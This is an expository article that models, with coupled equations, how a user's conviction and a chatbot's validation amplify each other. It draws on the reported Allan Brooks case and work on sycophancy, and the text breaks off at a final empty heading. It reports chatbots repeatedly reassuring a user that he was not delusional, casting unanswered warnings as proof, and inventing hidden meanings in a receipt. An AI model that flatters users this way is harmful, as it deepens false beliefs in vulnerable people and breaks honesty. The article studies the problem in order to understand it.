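# Loop gain, saturation and fixed points in models of mutual belief amplification between a user and a chatbot

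## The loop between a user's conviction and a chatbot's validation

In mutual belief amplification, a person and a chatbot push each other toward stronger statements of the same belief. The person states an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the person replies with more conviction, which draws a stronger affirmation. Researchers in psychiatry and AI named the process in 2025, after reports of people who had grown certain of false beliefs during long exchanges with systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers can model the process with two equations, one for each speaker, to work out whether the exchange settles, at what level, and what would change the outcome.

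Conviction is a number that measures how strongly the user holds a belief, and it changes from turn to turn. Validation is how strongly the chatbot's reply affirms that belief. Validation can be deserved, as when a chatbot affirms a correct proof. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm what the user has said whether or not it is true.

### A reported case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter on the outskirts of Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The New York Times later analysed his transcript, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reproduces its investigation. Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He came to believe that he had found a mathematical framework that could break the encryption behind global payments, and he sent warnings to security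 professionals and government agencies.

Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and the chatbot replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and the chatbot reassured him each time.

Only one person answered his warnings. ChatGPT said people weren't responding because the findings were too serious, which turned the silence into evidence for the belief. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that his certainty eventually began to weaken when no one responded. He then described the whole project to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance of its being true near zero, and his belief collapsed.

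Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full conversation. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI already had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that their output was not connected to the rest of the company's safety process. OpenAI replied that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Adler's remark is also relevant to modelling because it suggests that software can score validation reply by reply.

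ChatGPT's contribution is harder to determine. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, disagrees about the cannabis, and his own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

### The verbal account

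Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) offer the best-known explanation for such reports in *Technological folie à deux*. The paper first appeared as a preprint in July 2025, the month before the Times published its investigation. They argue that chatbot flaws do damage only in combination with ordinary habits of the human mind, so a list of the flaws cannot explain the risk.

They list sycophancy first among the factors on the chatbot's side and trace it to training. Companies tune chatbots on the scores that human raters give to sample replies, and raters like replies that agree with them. The second factor is role-play, meaning that a chatbot adapts its manner to whatever character the conversation so far implies. They add anthropomimesis, the design of human-like features into the product, which helps users bond with it.

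The human habits are older and better documented. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), and they reason toward conclusions that comfort them (motivated reasoning). They attribute intentions and feelings to things that talk (anthropomorphism). They also prefer like-minded company, so a user may well choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

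The loop starts when a user voices a suspicion or a grand idea. The chatbot affirms it fluently and confidently, and the user mistakes the reply for the independent opinion of a knowledgeable outsider. This strengthens the belief, so the user states it more firmly in the next message. The chatbot computes each reply from the whole conversation history, which now includes that message, so its next reply leans further toward the belief. The underlying model need not change for this to happen. Meanwhile, the user increasingly believes that the chatbot is a companion worth trusting, and some users withdraw from the people who might have objected.

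Dohnány and colleagues compare the result to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce, and support the comparison with simulated conversations. They say that "belief" is only shorthand when applied to the chatbot. They also call many aspects of the proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the dynamic is.

Their glossary lists a proneness to overcorrection, meaning that chatbots abandon their earlier answers too readily when users challenge them. This is hard to reconcile with the Brooks transcript. A chatbot that simply went along with the user's latest mood should have agreed with Brooks's doubts at least some of the 50 times, but he got reassurance instead. Perhaps he phrased the questions as someone who hoped for a yes, or perhaps weeks of enthusiastic replies in the history outweighed a single sceptical message. A model of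 the loop needs to allow for both possibilities.

In *Characterizing the spiral*, published in June 2026, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin propose a related hypothesis that three features of chatbots converge in an "amplification spiral", a phrase they borrow from people who have lived through such episodes. The first, linguistic alignment, is the mirroring of the user's words and sentence structure. The second, hyperpersonalized generation, is the creation of new material from the user's own ideas and history. In one case, a man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages, and the output purported to find references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The third is sycophancy. Distinguishing these features is useful because agreement alone would add no content to a belief, whereas elaboration gives the user new material to believe.

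They acknowledge that separate literatures support each of the three features, and that analyses of real chat logs lend the spiral some support, but that nobody has demonstrated the convergence. Nor has any reported case established that talking to a chatbot caused a delusion. The chatbot might have triggered the delusion, amplified one already under way, or only supplied its subject. They accept *folie à deux* only as a metaphor, because in the classical condition a dominant partner passes on a delusion already formed, and a chatbot has no delusion to pass on.

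Augustin and colleagues also concede that the spiral does not explain why only a minority of users come to harm. They cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, in which severe distortion of reality appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Sycophancy is far more common. Any account of the loop therefore has to explain how similar chatbot behaviour can leave most users' beliefs roughly unchanged but make a few users certain.

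### Conviction as a number

A user's conviction can be measured by the probability p that they give to the belief, or by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds spread out the top of the probability scale, where the difference between fairly sure and immovable is a percentage point or less.

| Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
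| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 |

In log-odds, an even chance is zero and disbelief is negative. The step from 50% to 60% measures 0.41, while the step from 99% to 99.9% measures 2.31, more than five times as much. This is reasonable because the second step would take more contrary evidence to undo. Log-odds have no upper limit, since a probability of 100% has no finite value on this scale, so a user's conviction can in principle keep rising long after any observer would have called it total.

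A high score measures only the strength of one belief and is not a diagnosis. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that definitions of delusion rely on certainty, resistance to correction and impossibility, and that any of these can be missing from a genuine delusion. They also suspect that long chatbot use may shift a person's whole sense of what is real and shared with others, without any particular false belief. A model that tracks only one belief would not capture such a change.

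### Three loops that fit the same description

The term "feedback loop" covers processes that end very differently. The table shows how a user's conviction, in log-odds, changes in three of them. Each turn represents one full exchange, so the change in conviction at each turn includes the chatbot's effect. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Loop | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Eventually |
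|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Runaway | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 4.25 | 6.28 | no limit |
| Two-level, lower start | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Two-level, higher start | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

In the settling loop, each rise is half the size of the one before, and the user goes from 73% sure to about 86% and stays there. This amplification would be harmless for most beliefs. In the runaway loop, each rise is one and a half times the one before. By turn 5 the user is 99.8% sure, and the rises are still growing.

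Both rows for the two-level loop use the same rule: if x is the present conviction, the next value is 5x²/(4 + x²). A user who starts at 69% drifts back to 50%, while one who starts at 77% climbs to 98%. Modellers call such a loop bistable because it has two stable levels, and which one a user reaches depends on the user's history. Bistability would explain a harm that affects few people, but so would a population in which most loops settle and a few run away.

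The first turns of a conversation show little about whether it will settle or run away. The settling and runaway rows match through turn 1. The higher-start row of the two-level loop speeds up until turn 5, as a runaway would, and its steps shrink after that. An observer who stopped reading at turn 4 could not tell that the row had a ceiling.

A fixed point is a pair of values, one of conviction and one of validation, that stays the same from one turn to the next. The table shows only the conviction values. The settling loop has a fixed point at 1.80, and the two-level loop has three, at 0, 1 and 4. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out. The point at 1 is unstable because a user exactly there would stay, but one slightly below would move toward 0 and one slightly above would move toward 4. The runaway loop also has a fixed point, at 0.20, but it is unstable, so no user stays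 there in practice.

Saturation is the weakening of a response as its input or its own level grows, and it keeps the loop from growing without limit. The two-level rule includes saturation, because its output stays below 5 however large x becomes. In a conversation, saturation could arise because a reply can only be so enthusiastic, and because the hundredth compliment probably moves a person less than the first.

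Damping is anything that makes a disturbance fade faster. If a user's excitement regularly cools overnight, each rise in conviction partly fades before the next session, and enough cooling would make a runaway loop settle. Outside input, by contrast, is anything other than the chatbot's echo that moves the user's belief, such as evidence or other people's opinions. For Brooks, outside input includes the unanswered warnings and the verdict he got from Gemini, since neither came from his conversation with ChatGPT.

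### Four paths of influence

The table combined the user and the chatbot into one number, but treating them separately gives four paths along which a disturbance can travel. The user's message affects how strongly the chatbot's next reply affirms the belief, and that reply affects the user's conviction. These two paths are called cross-influences, and each is the part of a speaker's next message explained by the other speaker's earlier messages. Augustin and colleagues cite early evidence that users who state a belief with more certainty receive more sycophantic replies, and that sycophantic replies leave users more certain.

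The other two paths run from each speaker to itself. Self-influence is the part of a speaker's next message explained by that speaker's own earlier messages. A user who was sure yesterday tends to be sure this morning, before the chatbot has written anything. The chatbot's earlier replies influence its next one because the conversation history contains all of them. Some products also have a memory that draws on earlier conversations.

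A small test from the Times investigation shows how much conversation history can matter. Reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the Brooks conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Both models replied much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation the excerpt came from. But when Brooks had described the same ideas to Gemini in a new chat, its response had led him to stop believing them. The test cannot show whether Brooks's messages or ChatGPT's had more influence on the replies, because the excerpts contained both.

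In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) separately estimate how users influence chatbots, how chatbots influence users and how chatbots influence their own later output. They find that a model with influence in both directions fits substantially better than one in which the human is the main driver.

The loop gain, L, combines the four paths in one number. Each speaker's rate of fading is one minus its self-influence, and L is the product of the two cross-influences divided by the product of the two rates of fading. If each self-influence is below 1, disturbances grow when L exceeds 1. If neither speaker carried anything over from its own earlier messages, both rates of fading would be 1 and L would be the factor by which each exchange multiplies a change, which is 0.5 in the settling loop and 1.5 in the runaway one. Persistence raises L quickly. Suppose, again with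 invented numbers, that the cross-influences are only 0.3 and 0.2 but both speakers keep 80% of their previous level from turn to turn. Then L is 0.06 divided by 0.04, or 1.5, so disturbances grow even though neither speaker moves the other much in any single exchange.

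## Writing the two equations and computing the loop gain

The simplest model of the loop has one equation for each speaker. Let c(t) be the user's conviction at turn t, in log-odds, and v(t) the validation in the chatbot's reply. One turn later,

c(t+1) = s_u·c(t) + g_u·v(t) + u

v(t+1) = s_b·v(t) + g_b·c(t) + w

The subscripts stand for user and bot. The model is linear, so each influence is a fixed multiple of the value it comes from, however large that value is.

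| Symbol | Name | Meaning in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| s_u | User's self-influence | Share of the user's conviction that lasts to the next turn without the chatbot's help |
| g_u | Chatbot's influence on the user | Rise in conviction from one extra unit of validation |
| s_b | Chatbot's self-influence | Share of the last reply's validation that carries over into the next reply |
| g_b | User's influence on the chatbot | Rise in validation from one extra unit of conviction |
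| u | Constant push on the user | Steady pressure from anything but the chatbot, such as mood, evidence or friends |
| w | Constant push on the chatbot | Validation that the chatbot gives however sure the user is |

The constant u is negative if, for example, the user's friends keep objecting.

Sycophancy can enter these equations through w or g_b. A chatbot that praises every idea equally has a large w, while one that praises an idea more as the user grows surer of it has a large g_b. The loop gain depends on g_b but not on w, so indiscriminate praise raises the level at which conviction settles but cannot make a settling loop run away. Two chatbots could score the same for average validation in a test and still have different loop gains.

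Validation has no natural unit, but the loop gain does not depend on which unit is chosen. If a researcher scores replies from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, g_b becomes ten times larger and g_u ten times smaller, so their product stays the same.

Researchers on marriage have used equations of this kind for decades. In *Mathematics of marital conflict*, Cook, Tyson and colleagues describe a couple's interaction by the level each spouse would hold if uninfluenced, each spouse's emotional inertia, and a function for the influence of one on the other. Inertia corresponds to s_u and s_b, and the user's uninfluenced level is u/(1−s_u). Their influence functions can be nonlinear, whereas g_u and g_b are constant slopes. *Variation in emotion dynamics over time is associated with future relationship outcomes* uses a fully linear version, which predicts each partner's feelings about the relationship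 from both partners' feelings at the previous time point, plus an error term.

### When the loop settles

Suppose that conviction and validation are slightly away from their fixed point, by x and y. The constants u and w cancel out of the equations for these gaps, leaving

x(t+1) = s_u·x(t) + g_u·y(t)

y(t+1) = s_b·y(t) + g_b·x(t)

After a while the two gaps keep a fixed proportion to each other, and each turn multiplies both by the same factor, λ. Replacing x(t+1) by λx and y(t+1) by λy gives (λ−s_u)x = g_u·y and (λ−s_b)y = g_b·x. Multiplying these two equations together removes x and y:

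(λ−s_u)(λ−s_b) = g_u·g_b

This equation has two solutions, and the larger one decides the outcome. Disturbances die out if it is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When both cross-influences are positive, the larger solution lies above both self-influences, and in that range the left side rises with λ. It is therefore enough to try λ = 1. If (1−s_u)(1−s_b) is greater than g_u·g_b, then λ = 1 is already too high and the true value is below it. Dividing one side by the other gives the condition for settling:

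L = g_u·g_b / ((1−s_u)(1−s_b)) < 1, with s_u and s_b both below 1

The requirement on the self-influences is necessary. If s_u is 1 or more, the user's conviction never fades on its own, so a push would have a lasting or growing effect even if the chatbot were silent. This can be missed by looking only at L. If both self-influences are 1.2 and both cross-influences are 0.1, the two rates of fading are negative, so their product is positive and L is 0.25, even though disturbances grow by 30% a turn.

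A chatbot that pushed back harder as the user grew surer would have a negative g_b, which makes L negative. Moderate resistance damps the loop, but very strong resistance can make conviction and validation oscillate more and more widely, so L below 1 no longer guarantees that the loop settles.

### How the loop multiplies a push

At the fixed point, c(t+1) equals c(t) and v(t+1) equals v(t). Writing c* and v* for these constant values, the two equations become c* = (u + g_u·v*)/(1−s_u) and v* = (w + g_b·c*)/(1−s_b). Substituting v* into the expression for c* gives

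c* = [u/(1−s_u) + g_u·w/((1−s_u)(1−s_b))] / (1−L)

The part in square brackets is the conviction that the same pushes would produce if the chatbot did not respond to the user's conviction (g_b = 0). Closing the loop multiplies that conviction by 1/(1−L).

With the invented values s_u = 0.6, s_b = 0.5, g_u = 0.3 and g_b = 0.4, L is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, so the loop amplifies a push 2.5 times. If a steady push of u = 0.2 acts on the user and w is zero, the push alone would raise conviction to 0.5, a probability of 62%. The chatbot responds with 0.4 of validation, which adds 0.3 to conviction. The next round trip adds 0.18 and the one after that 0.108. Each addition is L times the one before, and conviction totals 1.25, a probability of 78%.

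A single remark from a friend, or one exciting coincidence, pushes the user's conviction for only one turn, and the effect eventually fades, though the loop slows this down. With these values the larger λ is 0.9, so a disturbance halves in about 6.6 turns, compared with 1.4 turns without the loop. Summed over all turns, the extra conviction is again 2.5 times what it would have been without the loop.

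### Just below and just above the threshold

If g_b rises from 0.4 to 0.7 with everything else unchanged, L becomes 1.05 and λ becomes 1.011. Disturbances now grow by about 1.1% a turn and take about 63 turns to double.

Suppose there is no steady push, so the fixed point is at even odds, and something raises the user's conviction to 0.1 and validation in proportion. The user is then 52% sure, rising to 55% after 63 turns and 60% after 127. Someone reading the log at that point would see a person mildly interested in an idea and a friendly chatbot. By turn 317 the user is 96% sure, although the parameters haven't changed. A loop just above the threshold can therefore change slowly for many turns, and a sudden change late in the conversation need not have a recent cause.

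A steady push increases the early movement but does not make the threshold easier to see. In the table below, the user starts at even odds with no validation, u is 0.2 and w is zero. The entries for each turn are conviction in log-odds.

| g_b | L | Amplification | Turn 10 | Turn 30 | Turn 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.633 | 0.95 | 20 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 6.81 | 10 |
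| 0.70 | 1.05 | no finite value | 1.26 | 4.01 | 20.1 | no limit |

At turn 10 the users in the lower two rows are 76% and 78% sure, a difference that no questionnaire could reliably detect.

The middle row also shows that a loop can be stable in the strict sense and still be unsafe, since it settles at a fixed point of 10, a probability of 99.995%. The difference between this user and the one in the bottom row would hardly matter to a clinician. It would matter more to someone trying to reverse the process, because when the push is removed, conviction in the middle row decays with a half-life of about 61 turns, while in the bottom row it keeps growing.

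Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for 10 turns, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Over 300 such conversations, the simulated user's paranoia increased the chatbot's, and the chatbot's increased the user's. This is evidence that both cross-influences, and therefore L, were positive in the simulations. It does not show whether L was above 1, because that also depends on how fast each side's paranoia would have faded.

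### If the chatbot answers the current message

In the equations above, both speakers respond to the previous turn. A real chatbot reads the user's latest message before it replies, so a more faithful second equation would be

v(t+1) = s_b·v(t) + g_b·c(t+1) + w

The model of married couples in *The mathematics of marriage* (2002) has the same staggered form, with the husband responding to what the wife has just said. It scores each speaking turn in a discussion as positive minus negative behaviour.

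The change leaves the fixed point where it was, because c(t+1) and c(t) are equal there. The condition on λ becomes

(λ−s_u)(λ−s_b) = λ·g_u·g_b

At λ = 1 this is identical to the earlier condition, so the threshold is still L = 1. A quicker reply only speeds up recovery below the threshold and growth above it. In the example with L = 0.6, a disturbance now halves in about 5.4 turns instead of 6.6, and with L = 1.05 it doubles in about 49 turns instead of 63.

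The general version of this result is the Stein–Rosenberg theorem, which Philip Stein and Reuben Louis Rosenberg published in 1948. *Reuben Louis Rosenberg (1909–1986) and the Stein–Rosenberg Theorem* (Brezinski and Redivo-Zaglia, 2023) traces its history. The theorem compares two ways of solving linear equations by repeated substitution. The Jacobi method computes all the new values from the old ones, while the Gauss–Seidel method uses each new value as soon as it is available. When every influence is positive or zero, either both methods converge or both fail to, and Gauss–Seidel usually converges or diverges faster. If neither speaker carried anything over from earlier turns, the simultaneous version of the chat model would be the Jacobi method and the staggered version would be the Gauss–Seidel method. A round trip would then take two turns in the simultaneous version and one in the staggered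 version.

### Turns, messages and days

The coefficients also depend on how much conversation one step covers. Defining a step as one user message and one reply is convenient as long as the speakers alternate. The logs that Mehta and colleagues studied contain about 181,000 user messages and 210,000 chatbot messages, so they cannot consist entirely of such pairs.

Mehta and colleagues deal with this by giving each speaker a separate clock. When they predict a user's message, influence fades once for each user message, however many replies came between. They also add up all the chatbot's delusional messages since the user last wrote, so two such replies in a row count double. Their model resets every influence to zero at the start of each new conversation. That is a strong assumption if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and an even stronger one if the user keeps thinking about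 what it wrote.

Using single messages as steps preserves the order of events, but each speaker's value then changes only when that speaker writes, so the modeller needs separate rules for user messages and chatbot messages. With days as steps, the self-influence includes the effects of sleep, work and conversations with other people, but a day with 5 messages is treated like a day with 500.

The size of L also depends on the length of the step. Suppose that every day contains 20 turns and nothing happens overnight. Applying the turn-by-turn equations 20 times gives one daily equation for each speaker. The loop with a gain of 0.6 per turn then has a daily gain of about 0.004, because almost any disturbance has faded by the next day. The loop with a gain of 1.05 per turn has a daily gain of about 2.8. Both gains stay on the same side of 1, because multiplying a positive number by itself never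 moves it across 1. But the size of a gain measured per turn can't be meaningfully compared with the size of one measured per day.

Both versions have the same fixed point, but the constants in the daily version include the amplification within each day. A researcher with only daily data could therefore find a very small gain and wrongly conclude that the chatbot's responses had done little to strengthen the belief.

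A longer step can even create influences that were absent from the original process. If the user's self-influence is set to zero in the first example, conviction at one turn has no direct effect on conviction at the next. Over a two-turn step, however, the user has a self-influence of 0.12, because conviction affects the chatbot, which then affects conviction. *Instrumental Variables in Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives the general reason. For a linear process that runs continuously, the coefficients between observations are e^(Ah), the exponential of the table of underlying rates A multiplied by the interval h, and entries that are zero in A do not generally remain zero in e^(Ah). *Dynamic Modelling of Multivariate Dimensions and Their Temporal Relationships using Latent Processes* (2018), a statistical paper on Alzheimer's disease, recommends continuous time for causal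 questions but uses discrete steps because they are easier to compute. Chats have natural steps within a session, but clock time probably matters more between sessions.

### Richardson's arms race

The condition for runaway growth comes from a study of war. Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in the Friends' Ambulance Unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. He published them in 1919. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in their usual form, where x and y are the armaments of two hostile nations:

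dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each nation arms in response to the other. The coefficients α and β measure fatigue, the cost and weariness that hold armament back, and g and h represent grievances, which can be negative if a nation is content. Subtracting c(t) from both sides of the user's equation shows the correspondence:

c(t+1) − c(t) = g_u·v(t) − (1−s_u)·c(t) + u

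The rate of fading, 1−s_u, takes the place of fatigue, and the constant push takes the place of grievance. The lecture *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the arms race equilibrium is stable if αβ is greater than kl and unstable if it is smaller. The loop gain is kl/(αβ). The condition does not depend on grievance, so two contented nations can still have an arms race if they react strongly enough to each other. This led Richardson to suspect that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

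Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. To simplify, he gave both sides the same k and α. The model predicts that the yearly increase in total spending, plotted against the total, should lie on a straight line. Four points from 1909 to 1913 lay close to such a line, which had a slope of 0.73 per year and crossed zero growth at a total of about £195 million. The slope estimates k − α, and its positive value means the equilibrium was unstable.

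The combined budgets rose by less than 3% from 1909 to 1910, from £199.2 million to £204.8 million, and by 21% in the final year. Subtracting £195 million from each of Richardson's yearly totals, a calculation added here, leaves 4.2, 9.8, 19.9, 43.7 and 94.0 million. This excess roughly doubled every year, even in the first two years, when the totals grew slowly.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it rests on four points. The slope gives only the difference between k and α, while the loop gain depends on their ratio. The same line would give an L of about 3.0 if α were 1 per year and about 1.15 if α were 10. Smith raises the more serious problem that purely internal causes, such as a military-industrial complex in each country, can produce the same exponential growth with no reaction between the two sides. So can a shared response to a third country. A user's conviction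 and a chatbot's validation could likewise rise together because the user is becoming manic and the chatbot merely follows.

Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable arms-race equations of this type in military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to fit between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship apparently broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. He also points out that α can stand for fatigue, the speed at which a country approaches a desired level, or bureaucratic inertia, with no change to the equation. In a chat, 1−s_u could similarly reflect forgetting, boredom or doubt. Anyone who wants to raise the rate of fading would need to know which, because each would call for a different intervention.

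Richardson justified treating nations as deterministic by arguing that large groups behave more regularly than individuals. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he reminds readers that even this treatment is "a caricature". His justification does not apply to a single user, so the linear model is best understood as a description of average tendencies, around which individual conversations will vary a good deal. His remark, quoted by Smith, that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think" applies better to a person alone with a chatbot late at night.

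Richardson rejected a variant of his model in which each nation responds to the gap between the other's armaments and its own, so that it arms only to catch up. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this system is always stable while fatigue is present, which Richardson considered inadequate because arms races do happen. Similarly, a chat cannot run away if each speaker only moves part of the way toward the other's level. For L to exceed 1, at least one speaker must eventually answer a sustained rise with a larger one, on a scale common to both. Pure mirroring does not produce a larger rise, but a chatbot that adds new material to the user's idea might.

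The two-speaker threshold can also be wrong when more than two parties are involved. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. A user who takes the chatbot's output to an enthusiastic online group, then brings the group's reactions back to the chatbot, creates additional feedback loops that would not appear in the chat log.

### Conviction without limit

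Above the threshold, the linear model puts no upper limit on conviction. In the bottom row of the table, conviction passes 20 log-odds by turn 100, or odds of about 500 million to one. By turn 1,000 it would exceed half a million log-odds. Validation also grows, although no sentence can affirm a belief half a million times as strongly as another. The fixed point moves, oddly, to −10, on the side of disbelief. It is unstable, so conviction that starts above it rises without limit, and conviction that starts below it falls into ever firmer disbelief.

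Richardson's equations have the same defect. He thought exponential growth in armaments could end in war, and Smith adds that it could in principle end in bankruptcy, but the equations include neither event. Richardson later added terms for submissiveness, because weapons may intimidate an opponent as well as provoke one. For a user and a chatbot, the linear model is reliable only while responses remain roughly proportional to what provokes them. It can describe whether a small disturbance grows and how quickly, but the level at which conviction stops rising depends on how those responses weaken near their ceilings.

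## Adding saturation and finding the fixed points

To give conviction a limit, a modeller has to choose which response weakens, and that choice decides where in the equations the bend goes.

### Where the ceiling can come from

The chatbot's replies are the most obvious source of saturation, because a reply can't agree more than completely. Some measures of sycophancy have this limit built in. *SyPS* (2026), a method for measuring how much a chatbot's sycophancy varies with the wording of the prompt, defines a model's baseline as the average of the sycophancy labels on its replies, and an average cannot exceed the highest label. If saturation does come from the replies, it belongs in the chatbot's half of the equations, where increases in g_b·c(t) no longer raise v(t+1) past some level of conviction.

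A limit on validation also limits conviction. Suppose validation could not exceed 5 units in the earlier runaway example, where L was 1.05. Conviction would level off at (0.2 + 0.3 × 5)/0.4 = 4.25, a probability of 98.6%, instead of passing 20 by turn 100.

Increasingly strong praise may also have less and less additional effect on the user. To model this, a saturating function of v(t) replaces g_u·v(t) in the user's equation. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) uses a similar term, a gain multiplied by a saturating function of another agent's opinion, and interprets it as the opinion the listener perceives. Under this interpretation, a chatbot's enthusiasm could keep rising without the user noticing a difference. Boredom with repeated praise is harder to model because it depends on how much praise the user has already received, not only on the strength of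 the latest reply. The coefficient g_u would have to fall during the conversation, and might recover overnight.

Third, the user's own doubt may grow faster than their conviction. Near-certainty about an extraordinary idea raises questions that mild interest does not, such as why no expert noticed it before. Modeling this requires replacing the fading term (1−s_u)·c(t) with one that rises more steeply than c(t).

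### Reading the fixed points off a graph

Once a response is nonlinear, the fixed points may have no simple formula, but a graph can still show them. Angeli and Sontag worked out the method in *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, with cell biology in mind. They cut the feedback loop, hold the input constant until the system settles, and record the output. Repeating this for every input gives a curve, and the fixed points of the closed loop are the points on that curve where output equals input.

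For a user and a chatbot, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a level of conviction, hold it constant, and work out where validation settles.
2. Hold validation at that value and work out where conviction settles.
3. Plot the resulting conviction against the level chosen in step 1, and repeat for other levels.
4. Draw the diagonal line on which the two are equal. Every crossing is a fixed point.
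5. Read the slope of the curve at each crossing. The fixed point is stable if the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

In the linear model, step 1 multiplies a change in conviction by g_b/(1−s_b), and step 2 multiplies the result by g_u/(1−s_u). The curve is therefore a straight line with slope L, the loop gain. It crosses the diagonal only once, so the linear model has a single fixed point. With saturation, the slope varies along the curve, and the slope at a crossing is the loop gain for small disturbances around that level. The same loop can have a gain of 2 near even odds and 0.4 near certainty.

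The two-level rule introduced earlier, 5x²/(4 + x²), has fixed points at 0, 1 and 4. The slopes there are 0, 1.6 and 0.4, so only the fixed point at 1 is unstable.

Angeli and Sontag's proof assumes that more input never leads to less output, that each constant input leads to a single settled state, that all paths stay bounded, and that the curve crosses the diagonal wherever they meet rather than just touching it. Under these conditions, almost all starting points lead to crossings where the slope is below 1. The first condition matters most for chats. If lavish flattery made a user suspicious, more validation would lower conviction, which would violate this condition, and the slope test would no longer guarantee the outcome.

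### A ceiling in the user's doubt

In June 2026 Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, published a model with the ceiling in the user. It begins with a person who moves between a delusional view and an objective one without any chatbot. If p1 and p2 are the probabilities of the two views, r1 is the rate of drifting into the delusional view and r2 the rate of drifting out, then

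dp1/dt = r1·p2 − r2·p1

They define H as ln(p1/p2), the log-odds of the delusional view, and treat it as the strength of the user's conviction. A small change in p1 changes H by 1/(p1·p2) times as much, so dH/dt = r1/p1 − r2/p2. Since 1/p1 is 1 + e^(−H) and 1/p2 is 1 + e^H, this becomes

dH/dt = r1 − r2 + r1·e^(−H) − r2·e^H

Left alone, the user settles where p1/p2 equals r1/r2. A person with r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.4 would end up 60% sure.

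The chatbot adds the term aH, where a = a_e·a_f. The echo gain a_e measures how strongly the chatbot reflects the user's present belief, and the flattery gain a_f measures how much the user likes being flattered. The full equation, apart from a term for outside evidence, is

dH/dt = aH − r2·e^H + r1·e^(−H) − r2 + r1

One equation is enough because the chatbot responds instantly to H and carries nothing over from its earlier replies. The two gains appear only as a product, so their product is zero and the loop is open if either the chatbot echoes nothing or the user is indifferent to flattery.

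Ghosh and colleagues assume that the response, aH, is linear to keep the model tractable. As H rises, the chatbot's push grows in proportion, while the user's doubt, r2·e^H, grows exponentially. Doubt must eventually exceed the push, so H always stops rising.

If the user leans neither way, r1 and r2 have the same value r, and the equation shrinks to

dH/dt = aH − r·(e^H − e^(−H))

Near even odds, e^H − e^(−H) is close to 2H, so dH/dt is approximately (a − 2r)·H. A small lean fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. The fading rate is 2r, the loop gain L is a/(2r), and the threshold is L = 1, as in the linear model.

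Above the threshold, the fixed points other than zero satisfy

(e^H − e^(−H))/(2H) = a/(2r)

The left side equals 1 at H = 0 and rises steadily in both directions, so for any a above 2r there is exactly one positive solution and one negative solution of the same size. Both are stable, while the old resting point at zero remains but is now unstable. Mathematicians call this split a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of the levels plotted against a. A user who starts out leaning slightly towards the delusion ends at the upper level, and one who starts out leaning slightly the other way ends equally sure of the opposite.

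Ghosh and colleagues turn this split into a test for sycophancy. The tester starts several separate conversations from a state of confusion and gives each a slight lean. If the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence to suit each lean, it may be sycophantic. This test can detect the echo but not whether a particular user is above the threshold, because that also depends on a_f and r.

They also say that a user below the threshold acts as a rational Bayesian, which is generous. In the model, such a user's belief drifts from 90% back toward 50% even when no evidence arrives, whereas Bayes' rule leaves a belief unchanged without new evidence. The simulated users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) follow Bayes' rule, so no such drift pulls their beliefs back toward 50%.

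### How sure the user becomes

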